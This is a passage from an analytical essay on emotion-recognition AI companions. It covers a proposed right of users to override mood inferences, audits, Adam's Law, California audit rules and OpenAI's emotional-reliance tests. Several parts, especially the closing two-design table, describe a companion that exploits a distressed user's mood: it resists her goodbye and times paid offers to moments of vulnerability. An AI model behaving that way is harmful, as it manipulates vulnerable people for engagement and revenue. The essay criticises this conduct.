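The weights a and b determine how much the two extra terms count. Suppose an assistant classifies the woman as sad, with a 30% chance that she would reject that label. A wrong label carries a penalty of 1, and asking her carries a penalty of 0.5 because it is a little annoying. With a and b at zero, asserting "sad" has an expected penalty of 0.3, which is lower than 0.5, so the assistant asserts it. If contradicting her adds a penalty of 2, the expected penalty rises to 0.3 × (1 + 2) = 0.9, and asking becomes the better choice.

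Five mechanisms put this into practice. Override lets the user replace the system's reading with her own. Abstention means the system holds back when it is uncertain or when acting would go against her preferences. Consent and scoping are written as a file of rules that software can enforce. These rules might switch off emotion inference in some settings, list the emotions the system may ask about, and limit how often it may interrupt. For audits, Kim proposes measuring how often the system contradicts users' reports, how often it repeats a mistake after a correction, and how far its model of a user diverges over time from what she reports.

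Kim has tested the design only in simulations. The share of cases in which the system contradicted the user fell from 32.4% to 14.1%, and repeated errors fell from 36.4% to 13.2%. The system handed about 70% of decisions back to the user. The meaning of the first result depends on which cases the percentage counts. If it counts all of them, a system that handed back a random 70% of decisions would have done better, contradicting the user in only 9.7% of cases (0.3 × 32.4%). If it counts only the cases the system decided itself, the fall shows that the system chose sensibly which decisions to hand back.

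Kim regards the high rate of abstention as a form of respect, which it might be for a hiring tool. But a companion that stopped to check a user's feelings seven times out of ten would be exhausting, and every answer would give the company another report of their emotions. In ordinary conversation the system could often abstain as a tactful friend does, by doing nothing.

The measure of contradictions is also flawed because a system can score perfectly by agreeing with everything the user says. A companion that accepted "I'm fine" from a suicidal woman would have respected her interpretation but failed to help her. When the article appeared, Kim had planned but not yet run a 48-person study that could begin to show whether users find the corrections useful.

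### Does the right follow from the limits of measurement?

Kim presents the right as an ethical commitment. Inoshita tries to base it more firmly on the disagreement that remains no matter how many listeners label a remark. Inoshita treats the remark's meaning as the distribution of labels that a large population would give it, which looks narrower than it is in small samples, and then relies on the moral principle that nobody should treat a system as an authority on something it cannot recover. Inoshita gives that authority to the person who made the remark, partly because wrong labels from outside can distort how she understands herself.

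The mathematics is sound as far as it goes. Take the earlier invented split of 55% "tired", 30% "sad" and 15% "annoyed". The chance that two randomly chosen listeners would disagree is:

1 − (0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15²) = 0.585

If researchers estimate this disagreement from the proportions in a sample of n listeners, the average estimate is (n − 1)/n times the true value. Five listeners would give 0.468 on average, which makes the remark seem clearer than it is, while 1,000 would give 0.584. The larger sample lets researchers measure the disagreement almost perfectly, but doesn't reduce it. A quantity can therefore be irreducible but still recoverable, and Inoshita's principle applies only to quantities that a system can't recover.

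Inoshita replies, in effect, that real datasets have only a few listeners per clip and many possible labels, so nobody can recover the distribution for a single remark. That is true of most current datasets, but a company with enough money could pay for more listeners.

A deeper problem is that the argument shifts from how observers label the woman's voice to how she feels. She has no special knowledge of how 1,000 strangers would label her voice, and a good classifier might well predict their votes better than she could. She knows more about her own evening, including the meeting, the manager's face and whether she has slept. Her authority therefore has to rest on the difference between what observers think and what she feels, and on her having to live with the consequences. Neither depends on whether the observers disagree, since she could be feeling humiliated even if all 1,000 of them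 said "tired".

In *The Machine Is Certain*, a reply to Inoshita, Kim argues that a right based on ambiguity would shrink as measurements improved. Kim thinks the right should survive even if a system could predict some emotion extremely reliably. On this view, accuracy can justify a warning or a question but does not give the system the final word.

This version is more convincing, provided the right covers only how a user's feelings are interpreted. People sometimes misjudge their own feelings, as Kim and Inoshita both accept. If a woman says she is fine, a companion app may still ask whether she is safe. But it goes too far if it records her as "suicidal" despite her denial, or passes that label to someone who will treat it as fact.

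### Showing, correcting and deleting

Affective sovereignty requires that users can find out what the system has inferred about them. The dashboard experiment suggests that people want this and can use it to find mistakes, although the dashboard showed traits such as age and education rather than mood. Mood is harder to display, because a man who sees "anxious: 0.8" may start to wonder whether he is anxious, particularly if he trusts the app. A display that gives several possibilities, such as "you might be tired, sad or annoyed", makes it easier for him to disagree. Kim recommends reporting a range of possibilities like this where observers would disagree, and keeping the system's confidence separate from it.

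When a user corrects a companion app's inference about her emotions, the app must change how it responds. If she says she is tired rather than sad, and the app thanks her but continues in the voice it uses for grief, her correction has changed only a label on the screen. Kim wants users to be able to restrict an inference, set a date for it to expire or remove it, with effects on both the system's memory and its later behaviour. An auditor can easily test this by correcting the system, continuing the conversation and counting how often the mistake comes back.

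A company can easily delete a stored note such as "user seems low on Sundays". Deletion is harder when the system never writes such a note, because it can draw the same inference again from the voice recording or transcript. A button that deletes the label but keeps the recording gives the user very little protection. The company would also have to delete the source or stop the system from drawing that inference in future. It would have to keep the material out of training too, since removing one person's data from a trained network is very difficult.

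If a phone analyses the user's voice on the device and sends only the words, the company never receives the recording, so neither a thief nor a court can obtain it from the company. The words usually still have to leave the phone, because large models run mostly on companies' servers. An app could also exploit a mood estimate that never leaves the phone, for example by displaying a subscription offer when it detects sadness.

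### Keeping mood out of sales

A company can keep its estimates of users' moods out of its commercial decisions. The part of the system that chooses a tone of voice may use the estimates, while the parts that choose advertisements, prices, notifications and goodbye messages never receive them. This safeguard most directly addresses the use of these estimates for a hidden purpose, and it would make many otherwise dangerous estimates harmless.

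Adam's Law forbids operators to use personal information from a child's conversation to target advertising, but they may still use the child's age, approximate location, device information and any interest the child expresses in goods or services. A girl who asks for a good face cream may see an advertisement for one. A girl who says she hates her face has expressed a feeling, not an interest in a product, so an advertisement based on it would seem to break the law. The distinction is sensible, but companies' software will have to apply it to millions of ambiguous sentences.

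The law limits other uses of children's data to a short list of purposes, including providing or maintaining a service the child requested. A company might argue that maintaining the service includes working out which replies bring children back. A clearer rule would prohibit companies from using emotional data from adults or children to increase time spent in the app or reduce cancellations.

The way apps respond to goodbyes is easier to fix, as Flourish's result in the farewell audit suggests. Few other safeguards are as easy to adopt and as hard to fake. Outsiders can check compliance without the company's help by opening accounts, saying goodbye a few hundred times and reading the replies.

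### Audits, standards and companies' own tests

Outsiders cannot check from an ordinary account whether a company times its offers to users' moods. An auditor would need to see which data each part of the system receives, what the company rewarded in training, and what it measured when it compared versions. The results of the company's own experiments might be the most useful documents, because they would show whether it chose a version that kept lonely users talking.

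California will require audits of companions that children can use. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), the first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or by the operator's first release of a product if that is later, and another is due every two years. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the operator, and the fee may not depend on the result. The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. These are good rules, although the operator still chooses and pays the auditor.

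The auditor checks whether the operator has followed its policies and how it tested its protections, but is not clearly required to talk to the companion or measure what happens to its users. The public will receive only a high-level summary. The state's attorney general will get a longer one and may request the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. Parents choosing between two apps would learn more from a published count of the times each companion responded manipulatively when a user said goodbye.

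Engineers also have a voluntary standard, IEEE 7014, which the professional association IEEE published in 2024. It covers "emulated empathy", meaning systems that identify or respond to people's emotional states without necessarily feeling anything. The standard gives conscientious teams a list of matters to consider before they build a product, and gives auditors something to compare the product with. Companies can ignore it, and a company's claim to follow it doesn't show that its users are better off.

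Some laboratories test how their models respond to users' emotional reliance. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, alongside suicide and self-harm. It reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of reply in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. The large gain shows that companies can change these replies. But OpenAI defined a desirable reply, chose the conversations and had software grade the answers. The test also measures the model's replies rather than users' reliance, which develops over months. To show that the new replies reduce reliance, the company would need a randomised trial that followed users and their friendships.

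### One evening, two designs

Suppose a woman is talking to a voice companion at eleven at night and says in a flat voice, "I'm fine. I just don't see the point any more." She may mean a project, her job, or her life.

| | Without the safeguards | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Infer | Scores her voice as sad (0.8) and predicts that she is likely to stay online | Treats her words as possible distress and her tone as weak evidence |
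| Show | Nothing | "I'm not sure how you meant that", with the possible readings on a screen if she wants them |
| Store | The recording, the score and a note that she is vulnerable late at night | Nothing about her mood unless she chooses to save it |
| Do now | Comforts her, then says "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | Asks whether she means work or is thinking about suicide, and lets her leave when she says goodnight |
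| Do next week | Offers her a more intimate paid companion at eleven at night | Makes the same offers to her as to everyone else, at times unrelated to her mood |

The two companions may sound equally kind for the first minute. If she says she meant the project, the safeguarded one drops the question and talks about the project. If she says she would rather not discuss it, it gives her a crisis line number once and respects her answer. If she says she has thought about killing herself, it immediately offers to connect her to the crisis line, and the company adds one to an anonymous count of referrals.

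If she were 16 and lived in California, the rules in Adam's Law on crisis lines and record-keeping would also apply from July 2027, and the company would have to tell her if it was notifying a parent.

The safeguarded design can miss a user who is in danger. On another night she might be in just as much danger but say only "I'm fine, goodnight", and the app would let her go. A system that scored every voice and kept a year of scores might detect that she sounded worse than usual, but it would also raise the alarm about many people who had a cold. The company could let her choose this closer monitoring on a day when she feels well. The arrangement would include a named friend for the app to suggest calling and a date when the monitoring switches off automatically. She would then know what the app was listening for and why.
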